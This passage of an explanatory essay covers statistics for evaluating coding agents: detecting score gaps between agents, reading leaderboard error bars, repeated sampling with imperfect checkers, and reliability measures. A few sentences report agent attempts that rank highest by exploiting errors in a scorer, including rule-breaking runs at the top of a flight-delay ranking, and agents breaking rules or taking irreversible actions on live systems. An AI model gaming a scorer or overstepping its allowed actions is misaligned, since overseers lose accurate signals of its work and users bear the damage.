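| True gap | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

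Halving the gap between two agents quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. At the median deviation, raising the chance of detecting a 2-point gap from 80% to 95% increases the number of runs needed from 9 to 15.

Since $\sigma^2 = V/M$, the rule is equivalent to $nM = 16V/\Delta^2$. For a 2-point gap and a $V$ of 0.11, each agent needs about 4,500 attempts in total. That is nine runs of a 500-task benchmark or 45 runs of a 100-task benchmark with equally unstable tasks.

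The rule needs a value for $\sigma$, and a value that is too low can lead to too few runs. With the 0.49 points observed for *SWE-agent*, one run per agent would seem enough to detect a 2-point gap, but with the task-level estimate of 1.4 points, each agent needs eight. Jarmak cites a recommendation of at least 20 pilot runs, but even 20 leave $\sigma$ uncertain by about 16% if the evaluator works from total scores. Two runs of 500 tasks are enough to estimate it to within about 4% from the tasks whose results differ between the runs, although this method can't detect disturbances shared across tasks.

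Jarmak also advises setting $\Delta$, before seeing any results, to the smallest gap that would change the decision. If the experiment is too small to detect that gap reliably, a non-significant result doesn't show that the agents are equal. Significant results in such an experiment tend to exaggerate the true difference, because only unusually large observed gaps pass the threshold.

### Comparing the agents task by task

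The rule of 16 covers only run-to-run noise on a fixed set of tasks. For a conclusion about similar tasks, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty, but much of it cancels out when both agents attempt the same ones. If a benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, both agents benefit. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the two agents' results task by task and calculating the standard error from those differences. For agents 1 and 2 it is

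$$\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + V_1/n + V_2/n}{M}}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance of $p_1 - p_2$ from task to task. The more the agents agree on which tasks are hard, the smaller $\omega^2$ becomes. Pairing has no effect on the other two terms, because the agents' random choices are independent even on the same task. It therefore doesn't reduce the number of runs required by the rule of 16.

Miller considers a hypothetical case with 198 questions of evenly spread difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' success probabilities. Going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest gap that the test can reliably detect from 12.9 points to 6.8. Miller reports 13.2 and 7.5 points because the calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$, while the stated assumptions make it 1/12. With unlimited answers per question, the smallest detectable gap would still be 5.7 points,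 and only more questions could reduce it further.

If each agent attempts each task once, the comparison depends only on the tasks where their results differ. Suppose agent 1 solves 300 of 500 tasks and agent 2 solves 290. If 50 tasks were solved only by agent 1 and 40 only by agent 2, the difference of 10 has a standard error of about $\sqrt{50 + 40}$, or 9.5 tasks, and is well within the noise. If those numbers were 20 and 10, the total scores would be the same, but the standard error would be about 5.5 tasks and the lead would be close to significant.

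In most comparisons Wang examined, run-to-run noise was larger than the noise from task choice once the results were paired, so averaging over runs reduced the total noise a lot. One comparison used SWE-bench Verified to test two versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training). With one prediction per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, which is not significant. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

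Pairing works only if both agents receive the same tasks. Jarmak reviewed one planned experiment and found that one agent would get the original code and the other a modified copy under the same task name. Jarmak therefore treated the pairing as invalid.

### One leaderboard comparison from start to verdict

An archived copy of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI at 87.4% ± 1.8 and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 83.8% ± 2.3. The benchmark has 89 tasks. Submissions must include at least five attempts per task and cannot use custom time limits or extra resources, according to *Submit to a leaderboard* in the documentation for Harbor, the software that runs the benchmark.

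The first step is to find out what the ± means. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* notes that developers' error bars often show one standard error. A 95% interval is about twice as wide. Snorkel AI, the data company that hosts the copy, describes the ± on the previous version, 2.0, as a 95% confidence interval, and according to Wang, Terminal-Bench's intervals cover only run-to-run noise. The numbers fit a 95% interval of this kind. If 1.8 were a standard error from run-to-run noise over 445 attempts, $V$ would be 0.144, but an agent with an average of 87.4% can't have a $V$ above 0.110.

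Dividing each margin of error by 1.96 gives standard errors of 0.92 and 1.17 points. The 3.6-point gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.92^2 + 1.17^2}$, or 1.49, and a 95% interval from 0.7 to 6.5. On these 89 tasks, Astra in Codex CLI is therefore significantly better than Fable 5 in Claude Code. The agents' separate intervals overlap between 85.6% and 86.1%, but overlapping intervals don't rule out a significant difference.

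This result assumes that the pair was chosen in advance. A reader who scans all 17 gaps between neighbours on the 18-entry list has 17 chances of a false alarm. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 17, which gives 0.3%. The gap between Astra and Fable 5, with a p-value of 1.6%, is then no longer significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such tests, applied a similar correction to another public comparison, and a third of the gaps between neighbours were not significant.

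The leaderboard's intervals are too narrow for comparing the agents on tasks like these 89. The published figures imply a $V$ of about 0.04 for Astra and 0.06 for Fable 5, and a $D$ of about 0.07 for both. If their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the standard error of the gap rises to 3.2 points, and a lead of 3.6 points is not significant. It would be significant only with a correlation above about 0.93. The true correlation can be calculated from the submitted results, which Harbor makes public, but not from the leaderboard's averages. Even the larger standard error may be too small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual formulas understate uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks.

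The archived leaderboard therefore supports the claim that Astra in Codex CLI does better on this benchmark, but not that it would do better on similar command-line work. The leaderboard also doesn't show that the model itself is better, because the two agents use different scaffolds.

The next two agents are too close to rank. The archived copy has Fable 5 in Claude Code ahead of GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI by 83.8% to 83.2%, while Terminal-Bench's own website has GPT-5.5 ahead by 83.4% to 83.1%. The 95% interval for the website's gap is about −2.7 to 3.3 points. Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.3 points on these tasks would take about 1,000 attempts per task.

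If $V$ is around 0.05, five attempts on each of 89 tasks are enough to detect gaps of about 4 points. Terminal-Bench's instructions for version 4.0 still specify five attempts. *DeltaSelect* (Conn, 2026) reports that the DeepSWE benchmark, which is separate from the DeepSWE-preview model, uses four attempts on each of its 113 tasks. The SWE-bench leaderboard data that Wang analysed contain one answer per task. Setting a minimum number of attempts doesn't by itself make a ranking reliable, because the smallest detectable gap also depends on $V$ and the number of tasks.

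### When one run is enough

The main objection to repeated runs is their cost. Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.6 billion tokens for 60,000 runs on single tasks, or about 213 million tokens per run of the full benchmark. At that rate, testing for a 2-point gap between two agents with nine benchmark runs each takes almost 4 billion tokens, and testing for a 1-point gap takes over 15 billion. Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for academic groups, but argue that wrong decisions cost more in the long run.

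That argument is convincing when a lot depends on the result, but often a 1-point gap wouldn't change anyone's decision. The evaluator can then save the money and report the smallest gap the experiment could detect.

A single run per agent is enough when the gap is large. With $n = 1$, the rule becomes $\Delta \approx 4\sigma$, or 6 points for a standard deviation of 1.5. The gap between Devstral-2's two scaffolds is almost 29 points, far above that threshold.

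One run per task is also the best design when new tasks are cheap to create and the evaluator wants to know how the agents compare on similar tasks. With a fixed budget of attempts, each new task reduces both kinds of noise, while a repeated attempt reduces only run-to-run noise. Suppose $\omega^2$ is 0.07 and each agent's $V$ is 0.11. One attempt at each of 1,000 tasks gives the gap a standard error of 1.7 points. Ten attempts at each of 100 tasks use the same number of attempts but give a standard error of 3.0 points. The evaluator still needs some repeated runs to measure $V$. Coding tasks with reliable tests are expensive to create, so most evaluators have a fixed benchmark and can only add runs.

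Lowering the temperature is not a substitute for averaging over runs. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes 0 or 1. $V$ falls to zero, but $D$ triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce $D$.

Developers who test a new version of their agent every day need something cheaper than a full benchmark. Conn's method, DeltaSelect, picks a small, fixed set of tasks that are informative even when run once. Conn started from about 22,400 published runs of 50 model configurations on the DeepSWE benchmark. For each task, the method draws one run per configuration, correlates the results with the configurations' full benchmark scores, and repeats this 10,000 times. It ranks the tasks by the correlation each one exceeds in 95%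 of the draws, then goes down the list and takes every task that still fits the budget.

Only 22 of the 113 tasks had a correlation of at least 0.5 by this measure, which gives partial credit for the share of the new tests that a solution passes. With pass-or-fail scoring, only 11 tasks reached 0.5.

Conn used the selected tasks to revise an agent's instructions, running thirteen evaluations for a total of $27.86. The final version cost 58% less to run than the first, a significant difference (p = 0.008, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large by chance alone). Its score rose from 36.5% to 42.4%, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.33). A task set this small can show a large saving but leave it uncertain whether a 6-point gain is real.

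Conn intends the method for comparing two versions of one agent, not for ranking models, and requires developers to run a fresh baseline in their own scaffold. The method is also weak because the selected tasks separate strong models from weak ones, while a change to the instructions might help on quite different tasks, and the small set could miss that improvement.

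## Variance as a useful spread of attempts

Run-to-run variance gets in the way of comparing two averages, but a developer who can launch several attempts at a task and keep only one may want more of it. Researchers call this use of several attempts repeated sampling, and the case for it has three premises:

- The attempts differ in ways that affect whether they succeed.
- The developer can recognise a good attempt.
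- Failed attempts cost little and do no lasting harm.

In an early large test, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gave an agent 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite. The agent solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. The 56% relies on the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful attempts, and a developer with a new bug doesn't have those tests. The models are long out of date, but this limitation still applies to newer results.

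### Different wording or different approaches

Repeated sampling needs attempts that fail for different reasons, and attempts that look different can still fail for the same reason. Ten patches with the logic of run C in the `parse_price` example would all lose the price "0", even if their variable names differed.

The definition of diversity therefore matters. Comparing the text of two patches counts a renamed variable as a difference. Comparing their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, can ignore names but still treats two ways of writing the same loop as different. Running both patches on the same inputs reveals differences in behaviour, but only on those inputs. For long tasks, researchers can label each attempt by its approach and calculate how evenly the attempts divide among the labels.

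Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, did this for agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The main score is the share of attempts that earn a medal. Each agent starts by drafting up to five ideas. The researchers recorded which type of model each idea would train, such as decision trees or a neural network for images, and calculated the Shannon entropy

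$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the share of ideas that use type $i$. Five ideas of one type have an entropy of 0, and five ideas of five types have 2.32 bits. If three ideas share a type and the other two each have their own, the entropy is 1.37.

Across 11,000 trajectories from six models, agents with higher entropy won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. This is weak evidence that diversity helps, because the stronger models formed one cluster and the weaker ones another, so general ability could explain both the higher entropy and the medals. The entropy is also calculated over all tasks together, so an agent that always uses trees for tables and neural networks for images would score as varied even if its five ideas for each task were all of one type. Counting the distinct types within each task avoids this problem, and by that count the stronger models averaged 3.5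 and the weaker ones 2.8.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers told agents based on DeepSeek R1 to propose similar ideas and removed the parts of the prompt that encouraged variety. On 22 tasks with ten runs each, the medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one scaffold and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another. About half of the drop came from two competitions on text normalisation, where the low-diversity agents repeatedly tried to train the same model, T5, and ran out of time. The ordinary agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other approaches that worked.

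Variety thus protected the agents from ideas they couldn't carry out. This benefit is narrower than finding better ideas, and it may shrink as agents become better programmers. The changed prompt may also have affected more than diversity, as Audran-Reiss and colleagues acknowledge. *FML-bench* (2025) found that a research agent with a broad but shallow search did best on its tasks, while Claude Code had by far the lowest diversity score. Those agents differed in many other ways, so the comparison adds little evidence about the effect of diversity.

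Removing randomness can also lower the average score. DeepSWE-preview scored much lower at temperature 0, and Bjarnason and colleagues concluded that random exploration helps that model solve problems. But the model may simply work badly so far from 1.0, the temperature its developers recommend. Devstral-2, which has a recommended temperature of 0.2, did equally well at 0.

### When attempts share the same mistakes

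Extra attempts help little on tasks that the agent almost never solves. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small Llama 3 model solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. With ten attempts per problem, it solves only 61% of the 128 problems, because it almost never solves 44 of them.

A second model often fails on the same problems. The success rates of the Llama model and Google's Gemma-7B had a correlation of 0.80 across problems. Splitting the attempts between them raised the share of problems solved by 1.6 points, compared with about 5 points if their failures had been independent. The second model's average matters less than its success on the tasks that the first one fails. Suppose one agent always solves tasks 1 to 60 of a benchmark. A second agent that solves tasks 1 to 55 adds nothing, while one that solves only tasks 51 to 80 adds 20 tasks.

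Coding agents also share failures. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar counts 26 that none of 175 submitted systems solved and 67 that fewer than 5% solved. Some of those tasks probably have faulty tests like those OpenAI's audit found, so the counts overstate how much the agents' weaknesses overlap.

Developers who run agents in parallel can try to vary the attempts by telling each agent what the others have tried. The ordinary agents in the MLE-bench experiment received summaries of earlier drafts for this purpose. But the low-diversity agents received the same summaries and were told to propose something similar, so communication can also narrow the search. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports that authority within a group of agents reduces the variety of their ideas, and that stronger models produce better individual ideas but add less variety with each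 extra sample.

### Whether training narrows the spread

Developers train many coding models by reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the original models had higher pass@$k$ once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$. Three coding benchmarks showed the same pattern. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

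A hypothetical case with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, the model solves one with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.

| Attempts | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 5 | 46% | 50% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

Lower randomness explains only part of the loss in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the original model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, raised pass@k at every $k$.

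They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely but doesn't create new ones. One objection is that a large $k$ rewards lucky guesses, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest mathematics problems and found at least one valid derivation for most of these problems. They argue that in code, passing all the tests by luck is nearly impossible. This is less certain when the tests are weak.

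The broader conclusion is still disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if training follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. Milletarì and Kundu's results on business tasks fall in between, since their two versions of a Qwen model were almost equal at pass@20.

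Yue and colleagues suggest that poor exploration, or the lack of an environment to interact with, may be responsible. Their results are weak evidence about the newest coding agents, because their coding models wrote a single answer to a short problem. The training in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two NVIDIA models, includes complete software tasks that an agent works on for up to two hours. The loss also appears only after a hundred attempts, so it matters little to a developer who makes three.

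This kind of training depends on variance. The Nemotron team used 16 attempts per task and GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to the others at the same task. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, their scores are identical and the model has nothing to learn from them. For a task with $p = 0.01$, all 16 fail 85% of the time, while at $p = 0.5$ the attempts almost always include both passes and failures.

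### Five attempts with a fallible checker

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability 0.35, and a checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. On average, 350 of 1,000 attempts will be correct, and the checker will accept 315 of those and 130 of the 650 wrong ones. An accepted attempt is therefore correct with probability 315/445, or 71%.

More attempts raise the chance that the checker accepts something but not the chance that what it accepts is correct. Let $a = 0.315$ be the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and $s = 0.445$ the chance that it is accepted at all. If the developer takes the first accepted attempt out of $N$, Iyengar's formula gives the probability of success as

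$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

| Attempts | Pass@N | Correct attempt chosen | Wrong attempt chosen | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.0% | 31.5% | 13.0% | 55.5% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 58.7% | 24.2% | 17.1% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 67.1% | 27.7% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 98.7% | 70.6% | 29.1% | 0.3% |

Five checked attempts raise the success rate from 35% for a single unchecked attempt to 67%, well below the pass@5 of 88%. Another five add less than 4 points. A stricter checker would help more. If it accepted only 5% of wrong attempts, the success rate with unlimited attempts would rise from 71% to 91%. Accepting every correct attempt instead would raise it only to 73%, because a developer can make up for a wrongly rejected attempt by trying again.

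When an agent makes only one attempt, a checker lowers the success rate, because it rejects some correct work and there is no other attempt to use instead. Iyengar found this with a 32-billion-parameter agent on SWE-bench Verified. When a model that judges patches had to approve the agent's only attempt, the success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%. The success rate was highest with no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

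The same checker is much less useful on hard tasks. At $p = 0.05$, only 19% of accepted attempts are correct, so retries help least on the tasks where the agent most needs them. This matters even more if a wrong patch does damage. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed the tests. Even with free computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and with a high penalty it could be zero.

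The reason is that every rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. Suppose half of the tasks have $p = 0.35$ and half have $p = 0.05$, and accepting a wrong patch does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good. The first attempt has an expected value of +0.02. If the checker rejects it, the chance that the task is hard rises from 50% to 58%, and a second attempt has an expected value slightly below zero.

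Stroebl and colleagues also found that programs that pass the tests are wrong more often when they come from weaker models. This is compatible with Iyengar's finding that the share of wrong programs that pass basic tests rises from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, because a weak model writes many more wrong programs. At those rates, 22% of passing programs would be wrong for a weak model that is right 5% of the time, compared with 3% for a strong model that is right 90% of the time. If a strong model's single attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing programs are, no number of retries lets the weak model catch up.

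### How often real checkers are wrong

Maintainers would reject many patches that pass software tests. In March 2026 the evaluation group METR published a study in which four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions. Some of the rejected patches had poor code quality, while others broke other code or failed to fix the issue.

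If that share held for every task, a developer who took the first patch that passed the tests could merge it only about half the time, however many attempts the agent made. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. A patch with a style problem is also easier to fix than one that doesn't work.

Maintainers are fallible checkers too. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human patches that their projects had merged, and METR used this figure for its adjustment.

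Tests also reject correct work. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had flaky tests. They also checked 122 programming-contest problems and found that 35 had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the tests. More attempts can overcome random rejections, but not a test that accepts only one valid approach.

### Choosing among real attempts

When there are no adequate tests, developers can choose among attempts with a trained verifier, a model that predicts whether an attempt is correct. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) generated 32 attempts per task and used verifiers to choose among them. This raised the success rate by 4.5 points for its 32-billion-parameter agent and by up to 7.9 points for smaller ones, but the results remained well below pass@32. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap across ten leading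 models, which often generated a correct solution among several attempts but failed to choose it.

Selection has improved since then. *Before the Rollout Ends* (September 2026) tests a method that chooses among eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. The method closed 51% of the gap between random choice and perfect selection for attempts by Nemotron 3 Ultra and 49% for Qwen 3.6 27B, while the best rival method closed 27% and 35%. Another selector gave tied scores in 89% of the groups of Qwen attempts, which left the choice largely to chance.

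Asking several models to judge an attempt helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so it barely changed the final success rate. The judges' errors overlapped less on difficult science questions, where using nine judgements instead of one raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts per question.

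Majority voting among the attempts has the same weakness. If 35% of attempts give the right answer and 45% share one wrong answer, adding attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win. In Brown and colleagues' experiment on mathematics problems, 10,000 attempts included a correct answer 98% of the time, but neither voting nor a reward model, which scores each answer, selected it more than about 41% of the time. Voting is also harder to apply to code, because two correct patches rarely have the same text. A developer can instead run the patches on the same inputs and choose one that produces the most common outputs, but patches with a shared bug can produce the same wrong outputs.

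Choosing the attempt with the highest score is risky because an attempt can score highest by exploiting an error in the scorer rather than by being good. The flight-delay ranking, for example, had rule-breaking runs at the top. Iyengar found that the attempt one scorer ranked highest was correct up to 93% of the time on mathematics problems, compared with 81% for attempts chosen by judges. On science questions it was correct only about 43% of the time, and a single judge did better. A developer therefore needs a sample of attempts with known outcomes to test which selector works for the relevant tasks.

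### What a failed attempt costs

Bjarnason and colleagues' runs used about 426,000 tokens each on average, so ten attempts at one bug would use over 4 million. Many attempts can still be good value if the model is cheap enough. In 2024, Brown and colleagues spent $10.80 on five attempts per issue with a DeepSeek model across the whole benchmark, and solved 29.6% of the issues at least once. Single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. This comparison again uses the benchmark's tests to select the successful attempts, and it leaves out the cost of checking.

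Developers can save money by stopping early. If a checker only accepts or rejects, attempts after the first acceptance add nothing. Iyengar calculated that stopping there would save 5% to 25% of the budget on programming-contest problems without lowering success. A verifier can also judge unfinished runs. The method in *Before the Rollout Ends* chose better from the first 20 steps of each Nemotron run than the best competing method did from complete runs, and it used 84.7% fewer tokens. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) compares possible actions at each step, so the agent can drop a weak one before spending time on it.

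Instead of starting a new attempt, a developer can let the current one continue. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two options using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If an agent makes ten independent attempts and keeps the best, the odds that it beats one further attempt are ten to one, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. Using ten times the tokens on new attempts therefore adds 400 points. Continuing one session improved the rating faster than this at first but more slowly later, and from then on it was more efficient to start again. This assumes that the developer can identify the best attempt. If they select poorly, continuing may remain the better choice for longer.

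Repeated sampling also relies on failed attempts having no lasting effects. This is usually true when each agent works on its own copy of the code, with no access to live systems. But if an agent can send emails or change a production database, discarding its patch doesn't undo those actions. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of an irreversible mistake, ten attempts have a 9.6% chance of at least one, even if the developer picks a perfect patch.

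## Variance as a risk to whoever relies on one run

Repeated sampling suits a developer who can run an agent several times and choose among the results. Many people who use a coding agent can't do either. They run it once, often can't check the result in detail, and have to deal with the consequences if that run goes badly.

For these users, two agents with the same average can be worth different amounts. Take agents A and B again, where A always solves the same half of the tasks and B has an even chance on each. Suppose a working change saves $100 of labour and a broken one that nobody notices costs $200. On a random mix of the tasks, the user loses an average of $50 per task with either agent. But if the same kinds of task keep coming up, the user can learn which ones agent A solves and give it only those, gaining $100 each time. Choosing tasks this way doesn't help with agent B, because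 its expected loss is the same on every task.

This advantage comes from experience with recurring tasks. Someone with a single unfamiliar task has a 50% chance of failure with either agent, so run-to-run variance doesn't increase their risk. Agent A's consistency also helps little if the tasks it fails have nothing recognisable in common. Agent B is the better choice when there are good tests and retries are cheap.

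### When every task has to succeed

The more results a piece of work depends on, the higher the success rate it requires on each. If $m$ tasks are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all of them succeed is $p^m$, as in pass^k.

| Success rate per task | All of 5 tasks | All of 20 tasks | All of 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
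| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

To have a 90% chance of completing a whole job, an agent needs a success rate per task of 97.9% if the job has five tasks, 99.5% if it has 20 and 99.9% if it has 100. If the number of tasks grows tenfold, the failure rate per task must fall to roughly a tenth of what it was.

Multiplying success rates can mislead when failures tend to occur together. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) advise against it unless there is evidence that the failures are independent. They cite *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, in which Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 non-coding missions where one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the link between their failures.

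Suppose each agent fails on 10% of missions. With that much overlap, both fail on about 9.5% of missions, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. A chain that needs both agents succeeds about 89.5% of the time, compared with 81% if their failures were independent. But a second copy is a poor safeguard, because it succeeds on only about one in twenty of the missions the first fails.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

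The most detailed attempt to measure reliability is Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill, they divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs under the same conditions give similar results.
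- Robustness is whether performance holds up when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks its rules and how much harm that does.

Consistency has three parts. The first, outcome consistency, uses each task's observed success rate $\hat p_i$ over repeated runs, averaged over $M$ tasks:

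$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(2\hat p_i - 1)^2$$

Since $(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$, the true value is $1 - 4V$, where $V$ is the within-task spread. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0. DeepSWE-preview's $V$ of about 0.11 on SWE-bench Verified corresponds to 0.56. But the formula is biased upwards with few runs. With five runs per task, its expected value is $1 - 3.2V$, so agent B would typically score about 0.2 instead of 0. The estimator of $V$ given earlier, which divides by $n(n-1)$, avoids this bias.

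Trajectory consistency compares the agent's steps across runs. One version compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other compares the order. Suppose one run goes read, test, edit, test and another goes test, read, test, edit. The first version gives a perfect score because each action occurs equally often in both runs. The second gives 0.5 because turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of a possible four.

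Resource consistency measures how steadily an agent uses resources, such as money or time, across runs. The score is $e^{-r}$, where $r$ is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. In the flight-delay experiment, the three Hermes runs cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09, so for money alone $r$ is 0.73 and the score is 0.48.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. The tasks were 165 from the general-assistant benchmark GAIA and 26 airline requests from τ-bench whose answer keys had passed an earlier check. Neither benchmark is mainly about coding, and the study used only one scaffold for each, so results for coding agents might be quite different.

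Accuracy rose steadily over those 26 months, but overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. Rule violations became much less common in recent models. The researchers keep safety out of the reliability average so that the average can't hide a rare disaster.

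They also found a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents choose similar types of action from run to run but vary the order. By definition, two sequences with the same order of actions also have the same mix, and the formulas never score similarity of mix below similarity of order, so only the size of the gap between the two scores is evidence about agents.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so they vary more. The smaller models' low accuracy could also explain the result. An agent with an average success rate $a$ has a $V$ of at most $a(1-a)$, so its outcome consistency is at least $(2a-1)^2$. A model that succeeds 10% of the time scores at least 0.64 however erratic it is, while one that succeeds half the time can score anything from 0 to 1. For the same reason, a model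 may become less consistent as its accuracy rises from 10% to 50%, which could account for some of the slow progress. A fair test would compare small and large models on tasks that they solve equally often.

### Is a separate measure needed?

Until models always succeed, two with equal accuracy can differ as agents A and B do, so reliability needs to be measured separately. One objection is that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable, since a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in the limit, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic benchmarks and that researchers keep creating harder ones.

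The objection is stronger for work that agents already do well. At 99% accuracy, $V$ is at most 0.0099, so two runs of the same task disagree at most 2% of the time on average. The reply is strongest for people who keep giving agents the hardest work the agents can manage, where success rates stay well below 100%.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and repeated sampling only helps if the attempts differ. The researchers reply that users can change the weight of each dimension or leave it out. This is sensible, but it means a single overall reliability score can't rank agents for everyone.

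Trajectory consistency is the easiest part to leave out. If ten runs reach the same correct patch by different routes, most users lose nothing. An auditor might, because the order of steps can matter even when the final result is the same. For example, a customer-service agent should verify a caller's identity before it opens the account.

### Consistent but wrong

An agent that failed every task every time would have a perfect outcome consistency of 1. Real coding agents also tend to repeat their failures on a task. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and scaffold. Differences between tasks accounted for 71% to 82% of the variation in outcomes (the intraclass correlation).

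The largest group of runs used a Qwen3-Coder model in the OpenHands scaffold. Its intraclass correlation was 0.80, and 52% of the runs failed. These figures imply that another run of the same task would fail about 90% of the time after a failed run, but only about 11% of the time after a successful one. This is consistent with the assumption that runs are independent for a given $p$. Failures repeat because many tasks have a $p$ near 0, although a fault that affects every run of a task, such as a broken environment, would produce the same pattern.

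Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, examined such repeated failures by having four models attempt each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks five times. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, but only 44% of its patches passed the tests. All five of its patches failed on 19 tasks, compared with 33 tasks for Llama 4 Maverick, seven for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one of these tasks, the library Astropy silently converts a certain kind of array when a user adds it to a table. The correct fix removes the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning. Someone who ran the agent twice and took the matching results as confirmation would have accepted a wrong patch.

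Mehta concludes that an agent usually misreads a task the same way each time. The evidence is weaker than the example suggests. GPT-5's failing patches for the same task had a text similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. But patches for the same task tend to change the same file, whether or not they share a mistake. Across all 50 tasks, including those it solved, GPT-5's patches for the same task had an average similarity of 0.29. If both figures use the same measure, the failing patches were no more alike than GPT-5's patches for the same task in general.

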